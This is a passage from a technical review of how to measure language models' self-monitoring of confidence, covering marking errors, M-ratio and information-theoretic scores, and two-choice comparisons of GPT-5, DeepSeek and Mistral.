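Marking errors especially distort the scores of accurate models. Suppose a marker's only mistake is to mark 2% of correct answers wrong, and two models both have a true AUROC2 of 0.90. A model that gets 70% of 1,000 questions right has 300 real errors and 14 correct answers marked wrong, and its measured AUROC2 is 0.88. A model that gets 98% right has 20 real errors and about 20 correct answers marked wrong, and its measured AUROC2 is 0.70.

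When marking errors do depend on confidence, the bias can go in either direction. Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of marking answers and found that answer length often affected both the marks and the confidence scores. With several markers based on word overlap or similarity of meaning, length predicted correctness about as well as real confidence measures did. When language models did the marking, length was the worst predictor. The language models' marks were also the closest to those of people, who had checked 450 answers.

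Marking errors also tend to lower the AUROC of the best confidence signals most. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared human and automatic marking for seven signals. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the best signal had an AUROC of 0.92 with human marks, and the more accurate automatic markers lowered it by 0.11 on average. The worst signal's AUROC fell by 0.07 from 0.69. The formula predicts this, since the loss grows with the AUROC's distance from 0.5. Of 61 published papers that used automatic marking, only 14 had checked it against human judgement.

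Using a capable language model as the marker reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), such a marker agreed with a person on 96.5% of 200 free-form answers about medical images. That would be good enough for a model that is wrong 40% of the time, but the 3.5% disagreement rate is higher than the error rate of a model that is wrong only 2% of the time. The study also found that some AI markers are stricter than others.

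An AI judge's marks can depend on how a model expresses doubt. For *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a human expert reviewed 340 answers to which an AI judge had given the same error score, and found that the judge had been too harsh on a third of them. Some of these were correct answers surrounded by caveats. A model that hedges when its confidence is low would lose marks on its low-confidence answers, making its confidence look more informative than it is.

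Formatting can cause similar trouble. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) points out that smaller and compressed models often leave out the required "Answer:" label. A program that looks only for the label would mark these replies wrong even when the answer is correct, so its scores would partly measure how well a model follows instructions rather than what it knows.

Even a perfect marker will mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key is wrong. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) found incorrect keys for three questions in a sample of 50 from TriviaQA, and the answers to all three had been marked wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found a key that credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, while the model had correctly answered eight. More skilled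 models are more likely to lose marks in this way, because they are more likely to know the true answer.

Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that exact matching had marked wrong when DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the same 100 questions. Four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and three of Sonnet's 12 were correct. Correcting these marks and removing one disputed question raised accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet. Checking only the apparent errors takes little work when there are few, but it misses any wrong answers that exact matching accepted.

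Each of Cacioli's main TriviaQA scores is based on 5,000 answers. Adding more questions would narrow the intervals around the scores but would not remove any bias in the marking.

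## Other ways of correcting for skill

The M-ratio requires a two-choice task, and it still shifts with skill and with a tendency to report high or low confidence. Researchers have proposed several other scores that correct for skill. Some keep the M-ratio's logic but change its inputs, while others are based on a different definition of good self-monitoring.

### Observed-to-expected ratios

The M-ratio compares meta-d′ with the value an ideal observer of the same skill would have. Rahnev applied the same idea to older scores, including AUROC2 and two correlations between confidence and correctness, phi and gamma. Phi is the ordinary Pearson correlation. Gamma uses every pair of one correct and one wrong answer whose confidence ratings differ. It is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer got higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong one did.

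To find the expected value, Rahnev calculates d′ as usual and then locates each boundary between ratings with the formula for the criterion:

boundary = −½ × [z(hit rate at that boundary) + z(false-alarm rate at that boundary)]

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences whose answer and rating fall on the "certainly positive" side of the boundary, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that fall on that same side. This d′ and these boundaries determine the table of ratings that an ideal observer would produce. The expected value is the score calculated from that table, and the ratio is the observed score divided by the expected value.

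In the earlier worked example, with 20,000 sentences and a d′ of 2, the boundary between low-confidence and high-confidence "positive" answers is 0.88. The ideal observer would give high confidence to 65% of its correct answers and 19% of its wrong ones. The language model gave high confidence to 59% and 25%, respectively.

| Score | Observed | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
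| Gamma | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Phi | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Meta-d′ | 1.46 | 2.00 | 0.73 |

All four rows describe the same answers, so a ratio of 0.92 on one score can't be compared with 0.73 on another.

The AUROC2 ratio is the highest partly because AUROC2 is 0.5, not 0, when confidence is random. This also makes the ratio unfair to skilled systems. If a system with d′ = 1 and one with d′ = 3 both rate their confidence at random on a fine-grained scale, each has an AUROC2 of 0.5, but their expected AUROC2s are 0.66 and 0.90. Their ratios are therefore 0.76 and 0.56, although neither monitors itself at all. Subtracting 0.5 from both the observed and expected AUROC2 before dividing would remove this problem and would lower the ratio in the worked example from 0.92 to 0.75.

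Rahnev's human data fit this account. When the same people did easier trials, the AUROC2 ratio fell by 0.39 standard deviations on average (Cohen's d), compared with 0.11 for the gamma ratio, 0.17 for the phi ratio and 0.18 for the M-ratio. When he merged ratings to make people look more confident, the AUROC2 ratio rose by 0.09, the gamma ratio by 0.001 and the phi ratio by 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the M-ratio.

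The gamma ratio therefore did slightly better than the M-ratio on both tests. Rahnev still sees no strong reason to switch, since the differences are small and the M-ratio is far better established. Language models are another reason for caution because they produce so many tied confidence ratings. If a model gives 95 to every answer except one wrong answer, which gets 50, its gamma is 1, the highest possible value, even though its confidence separates only that one error from the correct answers.

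When a system performs near chance, the expected gamma and phi approach zero, so the ratios that divide by them become unstable, as the M-ratio does. The AUROC2 ratio avoids this because its denominator can't fall below 0.5.

### Fitting a model of noisy confidence

A researcher can also write down a generative model of confidence and estimate its noise directly. The model has separate parameters for skill and the quality of self-monitoring, so in principle the researcher doesn't have to divide one by the other. Rahnev tested two scores of this kind.

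In a model by Shekhar and Rahnev, meta-noise is how much the confidence criteria vary from trial to trial. The model assumes that the answer and the confidence rating rest on the same evidence. It draws the criteria from a lognormal distribution, which prevents them from crossing the line that separates the two answers.

Meta-uncertainty comes from CASANDRE, a model by Boundy-Singer and colleagues. To know how much to trust a piece of evidence, an observer has to know how noisy its evidence usually is. In CASANDRE the observer can only estimate this noise level, and meta-uncertainty is the noise in the estimate.

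The two scores have opposite biases. Rahnev scored both so that higher means better self-monitoring:

| | Effect of easier trials (Cohen's d) | Effect of higher confidence (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Meta-uncertainty looks almost independent of difficulty, but it is also imprecise. To measure precision, Rahnev lowered the confidence rating on a few correct trials and raised it on a few wrong ones, then divided the resulting drop in each score by that score's normal chance variation. Sixteen of the 17 measures were about equally precise, but the result for meta-uncertainty was only a little over half the average of the others. A noisy score tends to have a small Cohen's d for any effect, including the effect of difficulty.

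Rahnev suggests checking one score against another when skill might explain a result, just as researchers can use meta-noise to check whether a confidence habit explains a result found with the M-ratio. But if the two scores disagree, it is hard to know which to believe. In three data sets, the correlation across people between meta-noise and meta-uncertainty was 0.15, 0.03 and 0.06, which is very low for two measures of the same ability.

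Both models can fit several levels of difficulty at once, which would help with tests that mix easy and hard questions. However, noise can't be negative, so neither model can describe a system whose confidence draws on information that its answer did not use, such as a language model that spots a mistake while rating its answer.

### Whether these models suit a language model

*Reverse engineering of metacognition* (Guggenmos, 2022) offers the most detailed framework of this kind. It divides a decision into the answer, an internal reading of the evidence behind it, and the report. Noise can enter at the reading or the report, and separate parameters capture several kinds of over- and underconfidence. Guggenmos reports that the estimated noise, unlike conventional measures, is independent of performance. In the human data he used to test the model, more noise was associated with a lower M-ratio,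 though the correlation of −0.48 leaves much of the variation unexplained.

This independence relies on knowing the physical strength of each stimulus, such as its contrast, because Guggenmos's model measures noise on that scale. Without such a scale, a model can only measure confidence noise relative to the noise in the evidence. The earlier observer's evidence gets sharper while its confidence noise stays the same size. Between d′ = 1 and d′ = 3, the noise in its evidence shrinks to a third, so its confidence noise would appear to triple. Trivia questions have no equivalent of contrast, so a researcher who fitted a noise parameter to two language models would face this problem.

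The noise may also not follow a normal curve. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, explain that normal curves are plausible for perception because the average activity of many neurons tends towards a normal distribution. But on general-knowledge questions, people's ratings can pile up at both ends of the scale, because people either know the answer or don't. Meyen and colleagues warn that comparing people with algorithms is problematic when their noise distributions have different shapes, and the same applies to comparing two algorithms.

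At temperature zero, a language model's noise is mostly variation between questions, and its tendency to give confidence ratings of 90 or 95 is not random scatter around a true level of confidence. A perceptual model might still describe the results well enough to be useful. A researcher could test this by fitting the model to half of each system's answers and checking whether it predicts the accuracy at each rating in the other half. If it predicts well for one system and badly for another, their noise parameters are not comparable. Until someone runs this test, meta-noise is reasonable as a secondary measure on a two-choice task, but not as the main score.

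### Information about correctness

Information theory offers a way to measure self-monitoring without any assumption about evidence curves. Dayan's *Metacognitive Information Theory* asks how much a confidence rating reduces our uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is its entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

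Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. The information in confidence is the entropy of correctness before we see the rating, minus the average entropy that remains afterwards:

I(correct; confidence) = H(accuracy) − Σ (share of answers with that rating) × H(accuracy at that rating)

Dayan gives the example of a person who got 855 of 998 trials right, so the entropy of their accuracy is 0.593 bits. When the confidence ratings are split into high and low, the person was right on 415 of 420 high-confidence trials and 440 of 578 low-confidence ones. The entropies for the two groups are 0.093 and 0.793 bits, with a weighted average of 0.50, so the person's confidence carried about 0.094 bits of information about their accuracy.

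The raw figure depends on skill, since a system that is always right leaves no uncertainty for its confidence to reduce. Authors differ in what they do about this:

- Dayan defines two corrected scores. One divides the information by the entropy of correctness, I(correct; confidence)/H(correct). The other divides it by the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide.
- Cacioli's trivia study uses the entropy version, and so does *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), which warns that the score is not fully independent of accuracy.
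- Meyen and colleagues propose relative metainformation (RMI), which divides the information by the most that any two-choice system of the same accuracy could provide.
- Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, proposes three further measures and divides none of them by the entropy of correctness.

The divisor in RMI is based on a system that is either certain or guessing, and whose confidence always shows which. Such a system guesses on twice as many questions as it gets wrong, and each guess leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Its confidence can therefore carry at most H(accuracy) − 2 × (1 − accuracy) bits of information.

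### Testing the information scores on equal self-monitors

An ideal observer can be used to test whether dividing by entropy corrects for skill. Its self-monitoring is perfect at every d′, so a corrected score should not change with d′. The table also includes the two guessing systems described earlier, which know 40% and 80% of the answers to true-or-false questions and recognise their guesses equally well. The figures were calculated for this report, using numerical integration for the ideal observers, and do not come from any of these papers.

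| System | Accuracy | Information ÷ entropy of correctness | Information ÷ ideal observer's information | RMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer, d′ = 1 | 69% | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Ideal observer, d′ = 2 | 84% | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Ideal observer, d′ = 3 | 93% | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Knows 40% of answers | 70% | 0.17 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| Knows 80% of answers | 90% | 0.32 | 1.2 | 0.56 |

Dividing by the entropy of correctness fails the test badly. The ideal observer's score triples between d′ = 1 and d′ = 2, and the guessing systems' scores nearly double. A researcher who compared unequal systems on this score would therefore tend to conclude that the stronger one monitors itself better. Dayan notes that the ideal observer's score falls as d′ does, because the observer makes more errors that it cannot detect. The score is a useful measure of how much of the uncertainty confidence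 removes, but it does not measure efficiency. The person in Dayan's example removed only 16% of the uncertainty, but an unbiased ideal observer of the same accuracy would remove only about 20%.

Dividing by the ideal observer's information gives every ideal observer a score of 1 by design, but, like the M-ratio, it strongly favours the weaker system when systems guess. RMI gives the guessing systems nearly equal scores but gives the ideal observers very different ones. The raw information measure needs no assumption about how errors arise, but each correction for skill makes one and works when that assumption is right.

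Fewer of these corrections work for open questions. Dividing by the ideal observer's information requires a d′, and the simple form of RMI assumes two options. Meyen and colleagues extend the underlying limits to more options, but the system then has to give a probability for each one. Cacioli chose the entropy version because it works on any marked test. In his latest results, after he had corrected faulty marks, its values ranged from 0.151 to 0.300, and it put the four models in the same order as AUROC2 did, with Mistral falling from first place to third.

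Fitousi's measures do not solve the problem either. One of them, meta-U, is the information that confidence carries about the question and the answer together. It can differ from Dayan's measure on two-choice tasks, although Fitousi treats the two as equal there. Suppose a model gives a confidence rating of 90 whenever it answers "positive" and 70 whenever it answers "negative", gives each answer half of the time, and is equally accurate on both. Dayan's measure is 0 because the model's confidence carries no information about correctness, but meta-U is 1 bit because the rating shows which answer the model gave.

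The other two, meta-KL and meta-J, measure how much the distribution of ratings on correct answers differs from the distribution on wrong ones. Both become infinite if some rating occurs only among correct answers, which often happens when a model makes few errors.

Fitousi tested the measures on people who judged whether two photographs showed the same face. Seventy people took an easier test, with an average d′ of 2.51, and another 70 took a harder one, with an average of 1.01. Within each test, people who scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others. Between the tests, the measures disagreed:

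| Measure | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| M-ratio | 1.44 | 2.83 |
| Meta-U (bits) | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Meta-KL (bits) | 1.54 | 1.11 |
| Meta-J (bits) | 4.15 | 2.54 |

The paper prints 20.37 for meta-U on the harder test, but its significance test implies 0.37. Different people took the two tests, so nobody knows which group really monitored itself better. But measures that rank the groups in opposite orders can't all have removed the effect of skill. Fitousi says that how well they remove it still has to be tested.

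### Small samples, labels and levels

Information scores are too high in small samples, because random ratings always line up with correctness a little by chance. For ratings that carry no information, the average excess is roughly

(number of rating levels − 1) / (2 × number of answers × ln 2)

With eight rating levels and 500 answers, this is 0.010 bits. Dividing by the entropy of correctness makes it larger for more accurate systems. With random ratings, a model that is right 70% of the time would score about 0.01, and one that is right 98% of the time would score about 0.07.

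Dayan corrects for this by randomly shuffling the ratings among the answers many times, recalculating the information each time, and subtracting the average as an estimate of the excess. Because shuffling makes the ratings uninformative, this estimate may be slightly off for informative ones. The R function *estimateMetaI* instead treats the observed table as the truth, simulates new data from it, and subtracts the average amount by which the simulated scores exceed the original. With either method, the corrected score is still imprecise if there are few wrong answers.

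These scores also don't depend on what the ratings mean. A system that gave a rating of 100 whenever it was wrong and 0 whenever it was right would get full marks. Dayan points out that scrambling the labels doesn't change the score. Reporting every number too high therefore doesn't affect the score either, but a researcher should check that accuracy rises with confidence.

More confidence levels usually provide more information. In one human data set, Dayan found that the average score kept rising up to ten levels when the best cut-points were chosen for each person. A language model that uses only three numbers to report its confidence could therefore score lower than one whose confidence is measured by finely graded token probabilities. That difference is real if fine distinctions help the user. However, choosing the best cut-points on the same data used to calculate the score can also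 raise the score by fitting chance patterns.

Rahnev's assessment left out the information scores, so there are no figures for them to compare with his. *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (Knecht, Franz and Meyen, 2026) describes a plan to test these scores in the same way.

### A method built for language models

In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) present DMC, a method for separating a language model's self-monitoring from its skill. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B on eight sets of questions, from school mathematics to business ethics. They made two-choice questions by pairing the correct option with each wrong option and presenting each pair in both orders, so a four-option question became six two-choice questions. These six are not independent of one another.

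The resulting score, a fitted meta-d′ (with the criterion held at c) divided by the actual d′, is the M-ratio under another name. Wang and colleagues fit meta-d′ by least squares instead of maximum likelihood, which gives the ratings of wrong answers as much weight as those of correct answers, even when few answers are wrong. They also require accuracy to rise with each level of confidence. In the two-curve model, accuracy rises this way whenever meta-d′ is positive, so the requirement mainly excludes negative scores.

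GPT-4 had the highest average score and LLaMA2 the lowest. The table shows three ways of getting a model's confidence: asking for a number, asking for several candidate answers with a number for each, and sampling several times to measure how often the model repeats its answer.

| Model | Plain number | Several candidates | Repeated answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
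| GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models that perform better overall also monitor themselves better. The models rank in the same order in every column, but changing how confidence is obtained doubles GPT-4's score, which is a larger difference than that between any two models.

Differences in skill could still explain the ranking. In the earlier calculation with a noisy report, an observer's M-ratio rose from 0.42 at d′ = 0.5 to 0.73 at d′ = 2, although its confidence noise stayed the same. That increase of 0.31 exceeds the average gap of 0.23 between LLaMA2 and GPT-4. Confidence based on a few repeated answers has roughly this kind of noise, because the share of matching answers varies by chance. This way of measuring confidence also produced the widest gap between the models. Wang and colleagues do not report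 the models' accuracy or d′, so readers can't check how much of the gap the difference in skill would explain.

The main evidence offered that the method removes the effect of skill is that GPT-3.5's score varied by less than 1% (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across the eight sets of questions, while its AUROC varied by 29% to 73%. If skill still affected the score, the score should have differed between easy and hard sets. Taken at face value, this is a good argument against the confounding explanation.

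But the scores are too stable to take at face value. With a plain number, GPT-3.5's eight scores ran only from 0.319 to 0.328, a standard deviation of 0.003. With 500 independent answers, the standard error of an M-ratio was at best about 0.14 in the earlier table. At that rate, reducing it to 0.003 would take about a million independent answers for each set of questions, even if the true ratio were exactly the same everywhere. Wang and colleagues do not comment on this. Something in the procedure may be holding the score nearly constant for each combination of model and method, and low variation would then say little about skill. (A score that was always 0.5 would not vary at all.)

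They also found that combinations of model and method with higher scores did better on AbstainQA, a test of whether models decline questions they would get wrong. GPT-4 is both the most capable model and the highest scorer, so this result doesn't separate self-monitoring from skill either. Their ranking is suggestive at most, and all three models are now several generations old.

### The gain from withholding answers

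People often use a system's confidence to decide which answers to withhold. A simple score is therefore how much accuracy rises when the least confident answers are discarded. It can be calculated for any marked test without fitting a model, and users can understand it. A system with random confidence gains nothing on average, whatever its skill.

The gain still depends on starting accuracy. A model that is right 98% of the time can gain at most 2 percentage points. For an ideal observer, the two-curve model gives these values:

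| d′ | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, most confident half | Gain | Answers it can keep at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 79% | 10 points | 2% |
| 2 | 84% | 96% | 12 points | 57% |
| 3 | 93% | 99.7% | 6 points | 96% |

The gain rises and then falls with skill, even though all three observers monitor themselves perfectly. Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain overcorrects. Withholding half of the answers achieves a third of the largest possible gain when d′ = 1 and 96% of it when d′ = 3. On a two-choice task, a researcher could instead divide a system's gain by the ideal observer's gain at the same d′, but this relies on the same assumptions as the M-ratio.

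The last column is more useful for choosing a product. Someone who needs 95% accuracy should prefer the system that can answer more questions at that level, whether its advantage comes from skill or self-monitoring. These figures depend only on the order of the ratings, so raising every rating by ten points doesn't change them. Ties do affect them, because there may be no threshold that keeps exactly half of the answers.

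The table below compares these measures with the M-ratio. "Favours" means that the measure gives that system a higher score when the systems monitor themselves equally well.

| Measure | Task | Dependence on skill | Dependence on confidence habits | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-ratio | Two choices | Slightly favours the weaker system in people; either way in simulations | Favours high confidence | At least 400 answers, d′ above 1, enough errors |
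| AUROC2 ratio | Two choices | Favours the weaker system | Very little | As for the M-ratio, but stable near chance |
| Gamma ratio | Two choices | Slightly favours the weaker system | Almost none in people | As for the M-ratio, with few ties |
| Phi ratio | Two choices | Slightly favours the weaker system | Favours high confidence | As for the M-ratio |
| Meta-noise | Two choices | Favours the weaker system | Favours low confidence | As for the M-ratio; can combine difficulty levels |
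| Meta-uncertainty | Two choices | Almost none, perhaps because it is imprecise | Favours high confidence | More answers than the other measures |
| Guggenmos's noise parameter | Two choices | None if the model is right | Separate parameters for bias | The strength of every stimulus |
| Information ÷ entropy of correctness | Any marked test | Strongly favours the stronger system | Ignores labels; depends on how many levels the system uses | Correction for small samples, enough errors |
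| Information ÷ ideal observer's information | Two choices | None with normal curves; favours the weaker system with guessing | As in the row above | As in the row above, plus d′ |
| RMI | Two choices in its simple form | Favours the stronger system with normal curves; little effect with guessing | As for the other information scores | Correction for small samples, enough errors |
| DMC | Two choices | Probably as for the M-ratio | Probably as for the M-ratio | As for the M-ratio |
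| Gain from withholding answers | Any marked test | Rises, then falls with skill | None, apart from ties | Enough errors among the answers that remain |

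## What two-choice comparisons of AI models have found

Few comparisons of AI models use the M-ratio on two-choice tasks, which it was designed for. Liu and colleagues call research on metacognition in language models sparse and fragmented, and some published ratios, including those Cacioli withdrew, come from open-ended questions. Servajean and Servajean used two-choice tasks and far more trials than anyone else, so their results are the best available test of whether correcting for skill changes conclusions about AI models' self-monitoring.

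### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean tested OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and Mistral-Medium-2508. They stress that their paper is not a benchmark, and newer models have superseded all three, so the results are more useful for judging the measures than for choosing a model.

The three models classified sentiment, told speech from writing and detected a deleted "the", rating their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply as each answer. Each estimate used 20,000 sentences for sentiment and 10,000 for each of the other two tasks. The sample size for sentiment was based on simulations of a system with a d′ of 3.2, because all three models had a d′ above 3 on that task.

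They fitted meta-d′ with Fleming's hierarchical-model software, but used a function that fits each system separately, so the estimates for the three models were not pulled towards a shared average. When comparing the models, they also estimated d′ within the fit, so uncertainty about skill can widen the interval around the M-ratio.

With so many trials, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean therefore treated two M-ratios as practically equal if their logarithms differed by less than 0.05, which means the M-ratios themselves differed by less than about 5%. They counted a difference as practically significant if its 95% interval lay entirely outside that range, negligible if the interval lay entirely inside, and inconclusive if the interval crossed the edge.

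| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio (95% interval) | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 (0.82–0.89) | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 (0.66–0.73) | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 (0.81–0.92) | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 (0.59–0.72) | 0.63 |
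| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 (0.71–0.84) | 0.67 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.77 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 (0.62–0.79) | 0.57 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 (0.58–0.81) | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios and their intervals are below 1. By this measure, every model's ratings were less informative than an ideal observer's, but none were close to random.

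AUROC2 largely follows skill. Across the nine rows, its rank correlation with d′ is 0.90, compared with 0.45 for the M-ratio. The difference is clearest for DeepSeek, whose d′ fell from 3.24 on sentiment to 1.26 on the missing-word task. Its AUROC2 also fell, from 0.80 to 0.57, but its M-ratio stayed between 0.65 and 0.71 on all three tasks. GPT-5's M-ratio was just as steady. A successful correction for skill would produce this steadiness.

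Mistral's results fit that account less well. Its M-ratio was 0.69 at a d′ of 1.24, 0.77 at 2.30 and 0.90 at 3.27. Mistral may monitor itself better on sentiment, or its M-ratio may still be rising with skill, as it does for a simulated observer with noise in its confidence reports. Three tasks are too few to tell, since three unrelated values would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

### Where the two measures disagree

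DeepSeek on the sentiment task has a higher AUROC2 than GPT-5 on the speech-or-writing task, 0.80 against 0.73, but a lower M-ratio, 0.69 against 0.87. Neither gap is small compared with its uncertainty, so the choice of measure can affect which set of ratings looks better.

Comparing DeepSeek's sentiment ratings with GPT-5's ratings on another task changes both the model and the task. Someone choosing a model to sort film reviews would compare all three models on sentiment. Each of the three tasks allows three such comparisons between models, and AUROC2 and the M-ratio give the same order in eight of the nine.

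The exception is GPT-5 against Mistral on sentiment. GPT-5 has the higher AUROC2 and Mistral the higher M-ratio, although the intervals for the M-ratio overlap. The two models have almost the same d′, so skill can't explain this reversal, but tied ratings probably can. On a finely graded scale, an ideal observer with GPT-5's meta-d′ would have an AUROC2 of 0.88, close to GPT-5's actual 0.87. One with Mistral's meta-d′ would have 0.90, but Mistral scored only 0.85. Mistral seems to have given right and wrong answers the same five-point rating more often than GPT-5 did. A user who sees only these ratings would do slightly better with GPT-5's.

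Correcting for skill also matters least on the sentiment task, where all three values of d′ are between 3.24 and 3.27. Researchers can therefore compare AUROC2 directly. DeepSeek comes last on that measure as well as on the M-ratio, so the finding that its ratings were the least informative doesn't depend on the M-ratio.

The missing-word task best tests the correction for skill, because GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of DeepSeek or Mistral. GPT-5 led in AUROC2 by about 0.2, but skill alone would produce much of that lead. Its lead in M-ratio, which corrects for skill, was 0.12 over DeepSeek and 0.13 over Mistral. Both differences were practically inconclusive, even with 10,000 trials per model, so the task did not establish whether GPT-5 monitored itself more efficiently.

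The disagreements therefore show that the choice of measure affects the results, but not that the M-ratio is the right choice. When two scores disagree, either could be wrong, and nobody knows how well these models actually monitor themselves. The case for the M-ratio still rests on theory, simulations and human data, all of which leave room for bias.

### Whether known biases could explain the gaps

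On the same task, models differ in M-ratio by at most 0.21. The slope Guggenmos found in people would put GPT-5 at a disadvantage of about 0.13 on the missing-word task, so its true lead would be larger than the measured one. But if the models' stated ratings contain the same kind of noise as the simulated noisy reports, that noise could explain nearly all of GPT-5's lead.

The confidence scale is another problem, because one of the models used only two of its five levels. A fit to two levels has to match four independent proportions with three adjustable numbers, so it barely tests whether the two-curve model suits the data. The result also depends more on where the AI model divides high from low confidence. Moving that boundary changed the noisy-report observer's M-ratio by as much as the widest gap in the table.

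Tied confidence ratings also make the low AUROC2 scores on the missing-word task look worse. An ideal observer with a meta-d′ of about 0.87 and a finely graded scale would score 0.64, but DeepSeek and Mistral scored 0.57 and 0.55. Part of GPT-5's lead in AUROC2 could therefore come from giving more varied ratings.

The main concern with the sentiment results is a d′ above 3, which is higher than nearly all the human data. At that level, both d′ and meta-d′ depend on the far tails of the evidence curves, where real evidence is least likely to follow a normal distribution. Precision is a smaller concern because each model made roughly 1,000 errors.

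The sentiment labels may also be unreliable. The three models differed greatly in skill on the missing-word task but had almost identical skill on sentiment, which suggests a shared limit. Disputed labels could be that limit, because people labelled the sentences and some items are only sentence fragments. If the disputed labels were unrelated to confidence, they could make up at most about a quarter of GPT-5's apparent errors, because with a larger share even perfect confidence ratings would have given an AUROC2 below 0.87. This upper bound does not apply if the model was less confident about ambiguous fragments, which is probable.

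### What happened when one answer became risky

In a second series of experiments, Servajean and Servajean changed the prompt to describe one of the two answers as risky. A model that regulates its decisions sensibly should require more evidence before giving that answer, which would shift its dividing line c.

GPT-5 moved its decision criterion in every task when the prompt changed which answer was risky. The shift was 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.7 for DeepSeek and 0.4 to 0.6 for Mistral. These shifts test control, which alongside monitoring is the other half of metacognition, and a high M-ratio did not guarantee a large shift. On the sentiment task, Mistral had the highest M-ratio, but its criterion moved only about a third as far as GPT-5's.

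The same data can be used to check the M-ratio's assumptions that the two evidence curves are normal and equally wide. If they are, moving the line should leave d′ unchanged. In 23 of 27 comparisons between prompts, Servajean and Servajean found either no significant change in d′ or an inconclusive result. The largest exceptions were two comparisons for GPT-5 on the missing-word task, in which d′ differed by about 40%.

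Either the curves have unequal widths in that task or the warning changed how well GPT-5 looked for missing words, and the experiment can't show which. Unequal widths would not be surprising, because a sentence with a missing word may look obviously wrong or read normally, while intact sentences have less room to vary in how wrong they seem. GPT-5's M-ratio of 0.83 on this task is therefore more uncertain than its interval suggests, and the comparison depends more on the correction here than in any other task.

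### Newer two-choice studies

More recent studies have not repeated this comparison on newer models at a similar scale. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* covers five GPT models but gives an M-ratio for only one of them. GPT-5 and the older, smaller gpt-4.1-nano were equally accurate, so their AUROC2 scores can be compared without correcting for accuracy. However, each model made only six errors, which is too few to rank them.

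Much of gpt-4.1-nano's AUROC2 of 0.88 came from recognising easy cases. Five of its seven errors in the main analysis were among the nine cases that combined moderate signs of Alzheimer-type disease with signs of depression. Its confidence averaged 70 on those five errors and 76 on the other four cases, compared with 85 on clear cases with strong evidence, all of which it got right. Across all the cases, after adjustment for the strength and quality of the evidence, its confidence was still about 5 points higher on right answers, so it retained some sensitivity to individual errors.

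Ranjan and colleagues report both d′ and an area under the ROC curve for the type 1 task of telling a model's own words from the user's. They calculated the area by counting the confidence rating as positive when the model claimed the word and negative when it did not. A model can raise this area by monitoring itself better, without getting better at telling the two sources apart, so the area is unsuitable as the measure of skill in an efficiency ratio.

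Researchers have also tested whether the two-curve model describes language models at all. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave four models that accept images simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. They measured the gap between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. If this gap behaves like the evidence x in signal detection theory, it should do more than predict whether an answer is correct.

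The most demanding prediction is that confidence should rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones as stimuli get easier. When a stimulus clearly favours one answer, the evidence can land on the wrong side of the decision boundary only by a narrow margin. Kumaran and colleagues found the predicted pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B on all three of its visual tasks. On the contrast task, the logit gap rose with a slope of 8.08 on right answers and fell with a slope of −1.11 on wrong ones. The gap also predicted which answers were right among stimuli of equal strength.

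The models gave identical outputs to identical images, so they lacked the random noise that makes a human observer's responses to the same image vary. Kumaran and colleagues instead created variation by changing irrelevant details, such as the exact position of the shapes, while keeping the strength of the evidence fixed.

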